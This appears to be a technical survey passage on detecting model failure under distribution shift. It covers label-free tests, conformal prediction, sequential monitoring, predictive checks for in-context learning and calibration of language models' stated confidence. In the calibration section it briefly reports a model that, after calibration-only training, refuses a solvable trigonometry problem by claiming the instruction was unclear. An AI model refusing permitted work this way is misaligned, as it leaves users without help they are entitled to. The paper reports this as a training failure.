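A better score cannot solve the problem in general. Suppose a classifier answers yes-or-no questions and gives each answer a probability of 90%. In a reliable world, 90% of the answers are right, while in an overconfident world only 60% are. The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, and only the labels differ.

A test without labels can use the inputs, their features, the classifier's probabilities and the original training data. All of these have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so for any such test

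P(alarm | overconfident world) = P(alarm | reliable world)

If the test has a 5% false-alarm rate in the reliable world, it detects the overconfidence 5% of the time. More inputs would not change this. In one practical example, the PFN alarm of Nguyen and colleagues failed to detect changed labels.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about a classifier, one can determine its accuracy on new data only if the training distribution, the new inputs and one's assumptions about the shift together allow only one p(y | x).

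*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu et al., 2026) extends the argument to predictors that return a set of plausible labels. It constructs two worlds with identical inputs, where a class occurs in a certain region of inputs in only one of them. A method without labels must return the same sets in both worlds, so it either fails to cover the class reliably in the first or returns needlessly large sets in the second. Always returning every label would guarantee coverage, but the sets would be useless.

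The instrument that always reads 0.5 too high was an earlier example of the same problem. We could detect Case A without labels because the simulator specifies how much the readings should scatter around any θ, so extra noise is visible in the readings. An ordinary classifier has no such model of how labels produce inputs.

### Assumptions that make unlabelled inputs informative

Under **covariate shift**, the mix of inputs changes but p(y | x) does not. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of easy inputs right and 55% of hard ones. If one input in eight is hard, its accuracy is 90%. If seven in eight are hard, its accuracy falls to 60%, which we can calculate without labels for the new inputs. In general, we can estimate accuracy on the new inputs by weighting each labelled training case by p_new(x) / p_old(x). This works only where the old data include inputs like the new ones.

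Under **label shift**, the class frequencies change but p(x | y) does not. Assuming label shift can give a different answer from assuming covariate shift, even for the same data. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A calibrated classifier gives a patient with a negative test a 98.8% probability of being healthy. Later, half of all tests are positive. Under covariate shift, 98.8% is still correct. Under label shift, half the patients must now be sick, and only 90% of those with a negative test are healthy. We cannot tell from the test results alone which kind of shift occurred.

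Another option is to assume a limit on how much the labels can change, although unlabelled data cannot confirm that limit. If the probability of a correct answer can change by at most five percentage points for any input, accuracy in the reliable world cannot fall below 85%, which excludes the overconfident world.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the assumptions explicit by reproducing an observed shift on older data with known labels. The same shift may come from a change in the population or a fault in the data pipeline, and separating the two generally improved the paper's estimates of performance. This method resembles building a suspected misspecification into simulation-based calibration, and it too measures only the harm from changes that someone has reproduced.

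Methods without a guarantee may still work if real shifts rarely resemble the worst case. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), which proved the condition above, also proposes a simple estimate called average thresholded confidence. The method uses labelled data from before the shift to find a confidence threshold such that the share of inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new inputs below that threshold is the estimated new error. On newly collected versions of ImageNet, the best variant was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the recalibrated confidence. On one dataset with new subtypes of familiar classes, the same variant was off by 18 points. These results support using such estimates, but not relying on them for an unfamiliar kind of shift.

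### Tests based on disagreement

Disagreement tests look for shifts that leave the classifier's answers poorly determined. In Detectron, as *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes it, a second model learns to disagree with the deployed one on the new inputs while still agreeing with it on the training data. If it can disagree much more than it could on familiar inputs, the training data do not determine the answers there, and the test flags a shift.

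D3M avoids training a new model for each test. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, give the classifier a Bayesian final layer, from which they can draw many alternative sets of predictions:

1. Take a batch of familiar inputs and draw K alternative sets of predictions.
2. Record the largest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the classifier's own answers.
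3. Repeat for many batches to obtain a reference distribution.
4. Do the same for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds the 90th percentile of the reference distribution.

The table shows how often several methods detected shifts known to reduce accuracy, with 50 unlabelled inputs and a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Method | Heart disease, new hospital | CIFAR-10 images, newly collected | Tissue images, new hospital |
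|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The second column shows the advantage of disagreement. The new CIFAR-10 images look so much like the old ones that the distance test detected almost nothing, but the classifier was less accurate on them and the alternative predictions diverged. D3M's results for heart disease varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

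There is less evidence on false alarms. D3M raised few alarms on hospital records from after 2018, where accuracy hardly changed. It also detected a harmful shift from younger to older patients in the same records. But its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labels, and the alternative predictions would disagree equally often in the two worlds above.

### Conformal prediction under shift

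Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to turn class probabilities into sets of classes with known coverage. It scores each labelled calibration case, for example by 1 − p(true class | x), and finds the threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score does not exceed the threshold. The set includes the true class at least 90% of the time if the new and old cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

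This corrects a classifier that was overconfident on the calibration data, but a later shift can undo the correction. In both worlds, each set would contain only the classifier's answer, which would be correct 90% of the time in the reliable world and 60% of the time in the overconfident one.

Han and colleagues compared a single threshold with a separate threshold for each class under real shifts, with a target of 90%. They calibrated both approaches before the shift.

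| Shift | Average coverage, single threshold | Worst class, single threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 88% | 70% | 77% |
| Human actions, different sensors | 50% | 0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 images, corrupted | 84% | 39% | 67% |
| Household objects, clip art to photographs | 98% | 19% | 86% |
| Varied objects, sketches to photographs | 97% | 46% | 62% |

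In the fourth row, average coverage is well above the target, but the sets omit one of the 65 classes four times out of five. Separate thresholds mostly fixed this problem but did almost nothing when the sensors changed. In the last row, they nearly tripled the size of the sets and lowered average coverage among the worst tenth of classes.

New labels remove the need to guess which of these will happen. Han and colleagues use them to set thresholds that achieve the target coverage for every class at once, with a stated confidence. For 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the method needs at least 74 new labels per class, or 4,440 in total. If a class has fewer, the method includes it in every prediction set. Estimating every threshold to within ε takes a total number of labels proportional to K log K / ε², where K is the number of classes. Rare classes require more labeling, because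 someone must label many other cases to find enough of them.

### A stream of labels

Checking average accuracy takes far fewer labels. The earlier test with 20 labelled cases would raise an alarm 4% of the time in the reliable world and 95% of the time in the overconfident one. But repeating this test every day would produce a false alarm about once every 23 days in the reliable world. Sequential methods avoid this by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

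WATCH, by Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), does this with conformal p-values. Each new labelled case gets a p-value, which is essentially the share of calibration cases with a score at least as high. If nothing has changed, these p-values are uniform. The method starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against uniformity, multiplying its wealth after each case by

1 + ε(p − ½), where ε is −1, 0 or 1

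ε is chosen before the p-value is known. If the p-values are uniform, no betting strategy has a positive expected profit, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 and sets off a false alarm is at most 1%.

To avoid alarms over benign shifts, WATCH reweights the calibration cases to match the new inputs, as one would under covariate shift. A separate bet uses only the inputs:

| Bet on inputs | Main bet, after reweighting | Diagnosis |
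|---|---|---|
| Wins | Does not win | Benign covariate shift |
| Wins | Wins | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Does not win | Wins | Change in p(y \| x) |

When the labels changed on three regression datasets, WATCH needed an average of 116 to 190 labelled cases to raise an alarm, while a method that tracked coverage directly needed 537 to 803. In a test with a mild covariate shift, an unweighted version raised an alarm even though coverage had risen above the target, but WATCH did not. However, because WATCH bets on both high and low p-values, it could also raise an alarm when labels become easier to predict and the stated uncertainty is too large.

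Sequential risk monitoring tests for harm directly. It tracks the average loss since deployment and raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on this average exceeds the original loss by more than a chosen tolerance. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed by letting another model label the remaining inputs. In its basic form, their estimate at each step is

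loss on unlabelled inputs, using predicted labels + (loss on labelled inputs, using true labels − loss on the same inputs, using predicted labels)

The part in brackets corrects for errors in the predicted labels, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are. Better predictions make the estimate more precise.

In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, each step provided one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. The true average loss passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a useful but modest improvement over a method using only the labelled inputs, which raised one at about step 800. A method without labels raised none. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and lowering that chance would lengthen the delay.

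What the monitor detects depends on the loss. Counting errors detects lost accuracy, whether or not the stated uncertainty is still right. To monitor overconfidence, one could use

(1 + stated probability − correct) / 2, where correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

This averages 0.50 in the reliable world and 0.65 in the overconfident one.

Because the monitor averages the error rate since deployment, it also reacts slowly after a long period of good performance. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 40%, the true average takes another 200 steps to rise by five percentage points. After 10,000 steps at 10%, it takes 2,000, and both delays occur even if every input is labeled.

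## Predictive checks for language models that learn from examples in the prompt

In in-context learning, a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If the prompt contains ten film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the model can label an eleventh review. It can also write a new review and label that, whereas an ordinary image classifier cannot generate inputs. An analyst can therefore compare real examples with generated ones, as in a posterior predictive check.

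A posterior predictive check starts by drawing a parameter from the posterior, but a language model has no explicit parameter for the task in its prompt. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) uses a long list of examples generated by the model in place of the parameter.

### A latent task behind the predictions

On the Bayesian reading of in-context learning, the model behaves as if it had a prior over tasks, updated it on the examples in the prompt, and averaged its predictions over the tasks that remain plausible. De Finetti's theorem proves that this description is exact if the examples are exchangeable (equally probable in every order), however long the list. Their distribution then has the form

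p(z₁, …, z_n) = ∫ p(z₁ | f) × … × p(z_n | f) dπ(f)

Here f is a latent task and π is a prior over tasks. Both exist even if nobody specified them. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that the theorem applies to a transformer only if the joint distribution of everything it generates is exchangeable.

The latent task can be recovered from a long enough sequence. Suppose an exact predictor for the running example receives the 100 readings and generates more, one at a time, adding each to the list. As the list grows, its average converges to a value that differs from run to run. These values are draws from the posterior for θ, N((100/101)x̄, 1/101), even though the predictor has never represented θ.

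The evidence for the Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning is strongest for transformers trained on synthetic tasks. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a small transformer on regression problems with known Bayesian answers and found that the coefficients implied by its outputs were nearly optimal. The interpretation is a hypothesis for language models, because they learn from text that was not generated from a stated prior.

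### The generative predictive p-value

Jesson and colleagues start from a predictive check with held-out data. Let xⁿ be the n examples in the prompt and x_test a set of held-out examples with their correct responses. The procedure is:

1. Let the model generate an example, add it to the prompt, and repeat until the prompt holds N examples. Call this completed prompt x^N.
2. Generate a replicate dataset x_rep, drawing each example independently given x^N.
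3. Compute the discrepancy g of the replicate and of the held-out data, both given x^N.
4. Repeat M times, starting from the original prompt each time.

The discrepancy is the average negative log probability per token (a word or piece of a word):

g(x, x^N) = average of −log p(token | earlier tokens of the example, x^N)

The generative predictive p-value is

p = P( g(x_rep, x^N) ≥ g(x_test, x^N) | xⁿ )

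and the share of the M repetitions in which the replicate's loss is at least as high estimates it. A small value means that the real examples surprise the model more than its own do. If p is below a threshold α, the analyst concludes that the model is unsuitable for the task.

Doob's theorem justifies replacing f with x^N. If a task is drawn from the prior and examples are drawn from that task, the posterior expectation of a function of f converges to the function's true value with probability one as the examples accumulate. The main condition is that different tasks give different distributions of examples, and the others are technical requirements on the spaces involved and the function's average size. An infinite list of examples therefore determines the task, so p(x | x^∞) equals p(x | f). Jesson and colleagues use this to prove that, with infinite completions, their p-value equals the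 ordinary posterior predictive p-value with held-out data.

Real completions are finite, and the paper leaves the size of the resulting error to future work, but the running example gives some idea of it. With infinite completions, the variance of the final posterior mean across runs would equal the posterior variance. It reaches 66% of that with 200 generated readings and only 9% with ten.

A version that takes less compute skips the completion and conditions everything on the original prompt xⁿ. Jesson and colleagues call its discrepancy the negative log marginal likelihood, so we can call it the "marginal version" and the one with completions the "likelihood version". Here is how often the marginal version would raise an alarm in the running example, with an exact predictor, 100 readings in the prompt, 100 held out and α = 5%.

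| | Correct model | Case A | Case B | Quiet instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals for the next reading | 90% | 59% | 90% | 99.9% |

This is close to what a user would want. The check does not flag the surprising parameter in case B, and because it is one-sided, it also does not flag intervals that are too wide.

The marginal and likelihood versions of the check differ when the prompt leaves the task unclear. Jesson and colleagues compare two models that both predict the next value with N(0, 1). In the first, nearly all the variance comes from uncertainty about the task f, with f ~ N(0, 1) and x ~ N(f, 0.0001). In the second, nearly all of it comes from noise, with f ~ N(0, 0.0001) and x ~ N(f, 1). For a held-out value of 0.5, the marginal version gives both models a p-value of about 0.62. The likelihood version also gives about 0.62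 for the second model, but only about 0.006 for the first, because hardly any of the tasks that are plausible under the first model would produce 0.5.

They prefer the likelihood version because it shows when the prompt has too few examples. But it is the wrong choice for detecting overconfidence, because the first model would get a p-value below 0.01 for every possible held-out value, even if its prior were exactly right and its 90% intervals contained the held-out value 90% of the time.

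### Tests on Llama-2 and Gemma-2

The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which are much less capable than those in use now. For the tabular and image tests, Jesson and colleagues trained transformers with the Llama-2 architecture from scratch. For the language tests, they used Meta's pretrained Llama-2 7B.

| Test | Suitable tasks | Unsuitable tasks | Examples in prompt | Generated examples | Replications |
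|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Noisy curves from random neural networks | Noisy curves from a Gaussian process | 2 to 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Language | SST2, AG News | RTE, MQP | 4 to 64 | 10 | 20 |
| Image completion | SVHN house numbers | MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 objects | 2 to 8 | 8 | 100 |

In the language tests, a task was "suitable" if Llama-2 7B did much better than chance on it. The model could judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) and the topic of news stories (AG News), but it was barely better than chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and whether two medical questions mean the same thing (MQP).

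In the tabular and image tests, both versions separated suitable from unsuitable tasks better than chance at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. The likelihood version also did so in the language tests, but the marginal version was unreliable there with few examples and a low threshold. The marginal version had higher precision (the share of alarms that are correct), while the likelihood version had higher recall (the share of unsuitable tasks that cause an alarm) and was generally more accurate at α = 0.05. On tabular tasks the model had been trained for, the likelihood version's p-values were also lower where the prediction error was larger, but the marginal version's were not.

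The language tests used 20 replications, so their p-values could only be multiples of 0.05. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 therefore both raise an alarm only when none of the replicates reaches the held-out loss.

The ranking of the two versions did not hold on Gemma-2 9B, a newer Google model from 2024. Only the marginal version separated SST2 from MQP, while the likelihood version raised many false alarms at every prompt length. The two versions use completions differently, so the model's generated examples are an obvious possible cause, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

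It is also unclear how much these results depend on the model's answers. The formula that Jesson and colleagues give for their experiments averages the loss over every token of an example, including the question. If the question has 19 tokens and the label has one, the label gets a twentieth of the weight. A low p-value may then mean that real medical questions differ from the ones the model generates, whether or not it answers them well.

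To check for overconfidence, an analyst can score the answers alone. Suppose the model gives 90% to its answer on each of 20 held-out yes-or-no questions. The loss then depends only on the number of wrong answers, and the marginal p-value falls below 0.05 when five or more are wrong. This is the same test as counting errors on 20 labelled cases. It raises an alarm 4% of the time if the answers are right 90% of the time, and 95% of the time if they are right 60% of the time. A model that gives 50% to each answer and is right half the time would pass, because its stated uncertainty is correct even though it can't do the task.

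### Violations of the martingale property

The theorem behind the p-value assumes exchangeability, and one can test a consequence of exchangeability by sampling. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call it the martingale property:

p(z_{n+1} = z | z₁, …, z_n) = p(z_{n+k} = z | z₁, …, z_n) for every k

In one example, a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a language model to predict the rest. If the model first generates results for some of the remaining patients, its forecast for any other patient should not change on average, because the generated results add no evidence.

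A predictor can ignore the order of its examples and still give different probabilities for the next label and the one after it, which an exchangeable model would not do. Suppose it gives 90% to whichever label is in the majority so far, and 50% to each label after a tie. After a single "yes", it gives 90% to "yes" for the next label. For the label after that, averaging over both possible values of the next label gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) makes the general point that ignoring the order of the context does not by itself make an architecture exchangeable.

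Falck and colleagues gave several language models lists of random values to continue. They checked whether both the average value and the relation between successive values stayed constant along the generated sequence. They compared the results with the range that an exact Bayesian model produces under the same sampling.

| Data | Examples given | Examples generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 50 | 25 | Mostly within range, except GPT-4 |
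| Zeros and ones | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

They also measured how fast the spread of the sampled tasks shrank as the prompt grew. For Llama-2 7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than Bayesian inference implies, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt had few examples. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

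In theory, the likelihood version needs long completions because short ones contain little information about the latent task, as the 9% figure above shows. In practice, it needs short ones because errors accumulate. If the model has a 1% chance of going off course at each generated example, the chance that it does so at least once is 10% over ten examples and 87% over 200.

Newer models show a milder version of the problem. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the earlier answers left in the prompt. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of answers with a few independently sampled seed answers reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to match its own later predictions.

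Letting a model's beliefs settle did not necessarily improve them. On a test of common sense, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked once, but the answer it settled on without seeds was right 50% of the time. Five seed answers brought accuracy back to 78%, but the average gap between stated probability and accuracy was 0.197, compared with 0.107 for asking once. Log loss improved, from 3.04 to 0.88. Fine-tuning and seeds together reduced the gap to 0.067. Kim and colleagues accept that coherence doesn't guarantee calibration. Similarly, a wrong model can pass simulation-based calibration.

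Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, object that a failed martingale test doesn't show how much the failure harms prediction. They agree that sensitivity to order rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but they measure how much it increases log loss. After 256 zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was only 0.020 bits per example higher than that of exact Bayesian prediction, and the 14-billion-parameter version's was 0.011 bits higher. (They first mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution, to rule out probabilities near zero.) With 100 examples of a simple regression, the excess was 0.131 bits.

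This is a good defence of single predictions but a weaker one of completions, because the excess adds up across examples. At 0.02 bits per example, the model's distribution over lists of 200 generated examples would differ from the Bayesian one by 4 bits.

### Using the p-value without the theorem

If a model's outputs aren't exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem no longer implies that a latent task exists, so there may be no posterior predictive p-value for the generated p-value to approximate. Jesson and colleagues allow for models that are only approximately exchangeable, but their theorem doesn't cover such models.

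Some completions may still be useful despite the martingale violations, because weaker conditions can be enough. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) note in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that the sequence only has to approach exchangeability as it grows, which would permit the early drift that Kim and colleagues saw. These conditions are hard to verify, and tests on the tabular network TabPFN have so far been inconclusive because they need so many samples.

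Aswadi and colleagues also tried to recover latent tasks from completions, using transformers trained on synthetic data. In one experiment, each task was a regression with eight coefficients, which they estimated by fitting a regression to the completed list. For prompts like the training data, the fitted coefficients closely matched the exact posterior. For unfamiliar prompts, they matched neither of two plausible reference posteriors, and the team could not tell whether the network or the recovery method was at fault. Recovery worsened less on unfamiliar prompts in two simpler families of tasks. Still, the regression result suggests that the likelihood version may be unreliable on unfamiliar prompts, which is when users most need a check.

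The marginal version has the advantage of not needing a latent task. It tests only whether the held-out examples look like independent draws from the model's predictions at the actual prompt. An analyst can test this for any model that assigns probabilities, Bayesian or not, which may be why the marginal version worked on Gemma-2.

Either version can also serve as an empirical score, with a threshold set on tasks where the model's performance is already known. The nominal α is not a safe substitute for this threshold, because the false-alarm rate does not always match it. The marginal version's rate matched α closely on tabular data, but as the prompt grew, it rose towards α with Llama-2 7B and fell with Gemma-2. An empirical threshold has its own limitation, since one chosen on film reviews and medical questions may not suit a third kind of task.

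To compute the p-value, the analyst needs held-out examples with correct responses. The analyst also needs the probability the model assigns to each token of text it did not generate, which not every provider supplies. With the same examples, it is simpler to count the model's errors and compare them with its stated probabilities, which requires no replicates. The p-value is more useful for free-form responses, where many wordings are acceptable and errors are hard to count.

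### Probabilistic programs written by language models

The analyst can instead ask the language model for a probabilistic program rather than a prediction. The program defines a prior and a likelihood in code, and a standard sampler does the inference. For the running example, the program would specify that θ follows N(0, 1) and each reading follows N(θ, 1). This provides the prior, simulator and explicit likelihood that the Bayesian checks require, so every check for models with a likelihood applies to the program.

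Handing over the computation also makes the models' updating more accurate. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested language models on guessing games and invented protein experiments with known Bayesian answers. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated directly in the prompt. When they could reason step by step and run code, they came close to the exact posterior, even where it had no closed formula. In the protein experiments, however, the designers fixed the prior and the likelihood. An analyst with real data has to choose them, and a correct calculation from a wrong model can still give poor coverage, such as the 59% in case A.

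*Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined that choice with 200 test cases from ten families of models. Each case has a correct program and a faulty one. The faults included assuming normal noise for data with outliers, omitting a variable, and fixing the noise level too low, which is a version of case A. Every faulty program ran and returned ordinary-looking numbers. The table shows how often various checks flagged the programs.

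| Check | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (the program runs and returns finite numbers) | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out log density, compared with the correct program | 59% | 0% |
| Predictive checks and sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus held-out density compared with the best of several standard models | 78% | 2% |
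| The same, but compared with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

Simulation-based calibration flagged faulty and correct programs equally often, as expected, since it never uses the real data. The last row is an upper bound because it relies on the correct program, and an analyst who had that program would not need the check. Without the correct program, between 22% and 38% of the faults went unnoticed.

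The predictive checks compared means, standard deviations, maxima and numbers of zeros, so they missed faults that leave these unchanged. The full set of checks caught only 26% of programs with a wrong link between the predictors and the outcome. Some programs passed because their predictions were too wide, which hid a missing level of grouping. The checks also cannot distinguish between two programs that make the same predictions but rest on different causal assumptions.

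Xu and colleagues then gave nine language models neutral descriptions of nine kinds of dataset and had them write programs from scratch. Judged against the known process that generated the data, between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o-mini) of the programs that ran were misspecified, and unit tests caught none of them.

The checks also helped repair misspecified programs. Xu and colleagues gave each of the seven more capable models the misspecified programs it had written, 98 in total, along with different kinds of feedback.

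| Feedback to the model | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Results of the statistical checks | 84% |
| Review by another language model | 71% |
| General checklist for Bayesian modelling | 63% |
| None, only a request for a corrected version | 46% |
| Results of the unit tests | 36% |

Unit-test feedback did worse than no feedback here and in a larger experiment with deliberately inserted faults. Xu and colleagues attribute this to false reassurance, because a report that all tests passed discourages needed changes to the program.

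In case A, a check on the standard deviation would show that the readings scatter twice as much as the program allows. A capable model could then change the program to estimate the noise level from the data, which would bring the coverage of the 90% intervals back to about 90%. Methods that use only the language model's own predictions offer no repair this direct.

The approach suits data that a fairly small statistical model can describe, and Xu and colleagues tested only classical models with few parameters. Nobody can write down a useful likelihood for the text of film reviews, for example. The checks also apply to the program's posterior, so they provide no evidence about how much confidence the same language model would express if a user asked it the question directly.

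## Confidence stated by language models on unfamiliar tasks

A user can measure a language model's confidence in three ways. One is to average the probabilities of the tokens in its response, or only of those in its final answer. Another is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. The simplest is to ask the model how sure it is, and it will write something like "90%".

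Token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers both come from the model's predictive distribution over text, but one meaning can have many wordings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation", then 20% and 40% after a harmless change to the prompt. The most likely phrase has changed, but the probability of an urgent response is still 60%. Agreement estimates that 60% if both phrases count as the same answer.

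A language model generates its stated confidence as text. Nothing makes the number match the model's probability of generating the answer, so a model that gives the same answer in only 60 of 100 attempts can write "90%" every time. The number is not computed from a posterior either, so there are no draws for simulation-based calibration (SBC) to rank or for a predictive check to simulate data from. One can only test whether answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time.

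### Calibration error and Brier score

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin b) × | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − correct)², where correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

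Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five of them and gets four right, and states 60% on the other five and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is their average here, is 0.15. A second model gives the same answers but always states 60%, its overall accuracy, so its ECE is 0.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
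|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% or 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Always states 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The second model has a perfect ECE, although its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong. It resembles the network that returns the prior and passes SBC. The first model does better on both the Brier score and the AUROC, which here is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

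If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². A stated 90% therefore scores 0.09 on average if the model is right 90% of the time, and 0.33 if it is right 60% of the time. Neither the Brier score nor the expected calibration error (ECE) distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, so an ECE of 0.30 could reflect either.

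### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Developers can train a model to state better-calibrated confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The first confidence is rewarded for matching the share of sampled answers to that question that are correct, and the second for matching whether the particular answer is correct.

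Two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, were trained on 30,000 mathematics problems. Their final stated confidence was then tested on other subjects as well. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after this training.

| Test questions | 7B before | 7B after | 30B before | 30B after | Accuracy, 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.022 | 82% |
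| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.025 | 58% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.111 | 57% |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.399 | 5% |

The training helped on every test, including the unfamiliar ones. Rewarding only right answers had the opposite effect, and raised the larger model's ECE on GPQA from 0.248 to 0.400. (The mathematics results are somewhat flattering, because Finlay and colleagues used the same questions to choose which stage of training to report.)

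Despite the improvement on SimpleQA, the larger model was still badly overconfident. If its confidence was too high in every bin, its average confidence was about 45%, while its accuracy was 5%. Its Brier score was 0.214, much worse than the 0.047 it would have got by always stating 5%. On GPQA, the smaller model scored 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by always stating its accuracy of 38%. However, finding the right constant for a new subject requires labelled answers.

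In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) suggest that stated confidence adapts too little because reinforcement learning can reward only the values a model tries, and models rarely try low ones. Before calibration training, three reasoning models stated confidence below 50% on fewer than one in twenty mathematics answers, and their confidence was high even when they were wrong. After calibration training with reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

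Their remedy is to fine-tune the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples whose confidence targets cover the whole range evenly. With one standard reward, this reduced the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight benchmarks of general reasoning and knowledge. The training data were all mathematics, and the ECE was higher on the general benchmarks than on the mathematics ones for each of the five reinforcement learning methods they tried, with or without the fine-tuning.

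Calibration training can also make a model's answers worse. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model for accuracy and then only for calibration. The model learned to refuse, which made it very well calibrated but useless. Given a solvable trigonometry problem, it stated a confidence of 0.5% and replied that the instruction was unclear. The paper's method, CoCA, avoids this by training the answer and the confidence together, with a separate reward for each.

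### Signals inside the model

A probe is a small network that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer will be right. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a probe on mathematics and compared its predictions with the model's stated confidence. These are the expected calibration errors (ECEs) for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, whose accuracy was about 50% on mathematics, 77% on code and 30% on factual questions.

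| | Mathematics | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence without calibration training | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Stated confidence with CoCA | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

On code, the probe was much worse than the model's untrained stated confidence. Its ECE was 0.71 at 77% accuracy, which must come mainly from underconfidence. If its confidence was too low throughout, it averaged about 6%. On factual questions, the probe kept much of its advantage and had a lower ECE than CoCA. But with the smallest model, its ECE on factual questions was 0.46 at 20% accuracy, which must come mainly from overconfidence. The direction of the probe's error under shift is therefore unpredictable. The probe also ranked answers less well under shift. The 7B model's AUROC fell from 0.84 on mathematics to 0.62 on code and 0.64 on factual questions.

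*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines how a model's internal signal of its accuracy relates to the confidence it states. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in the activations had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's accuracy over repeated attempts, and a different direction predicted its stated confidence. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

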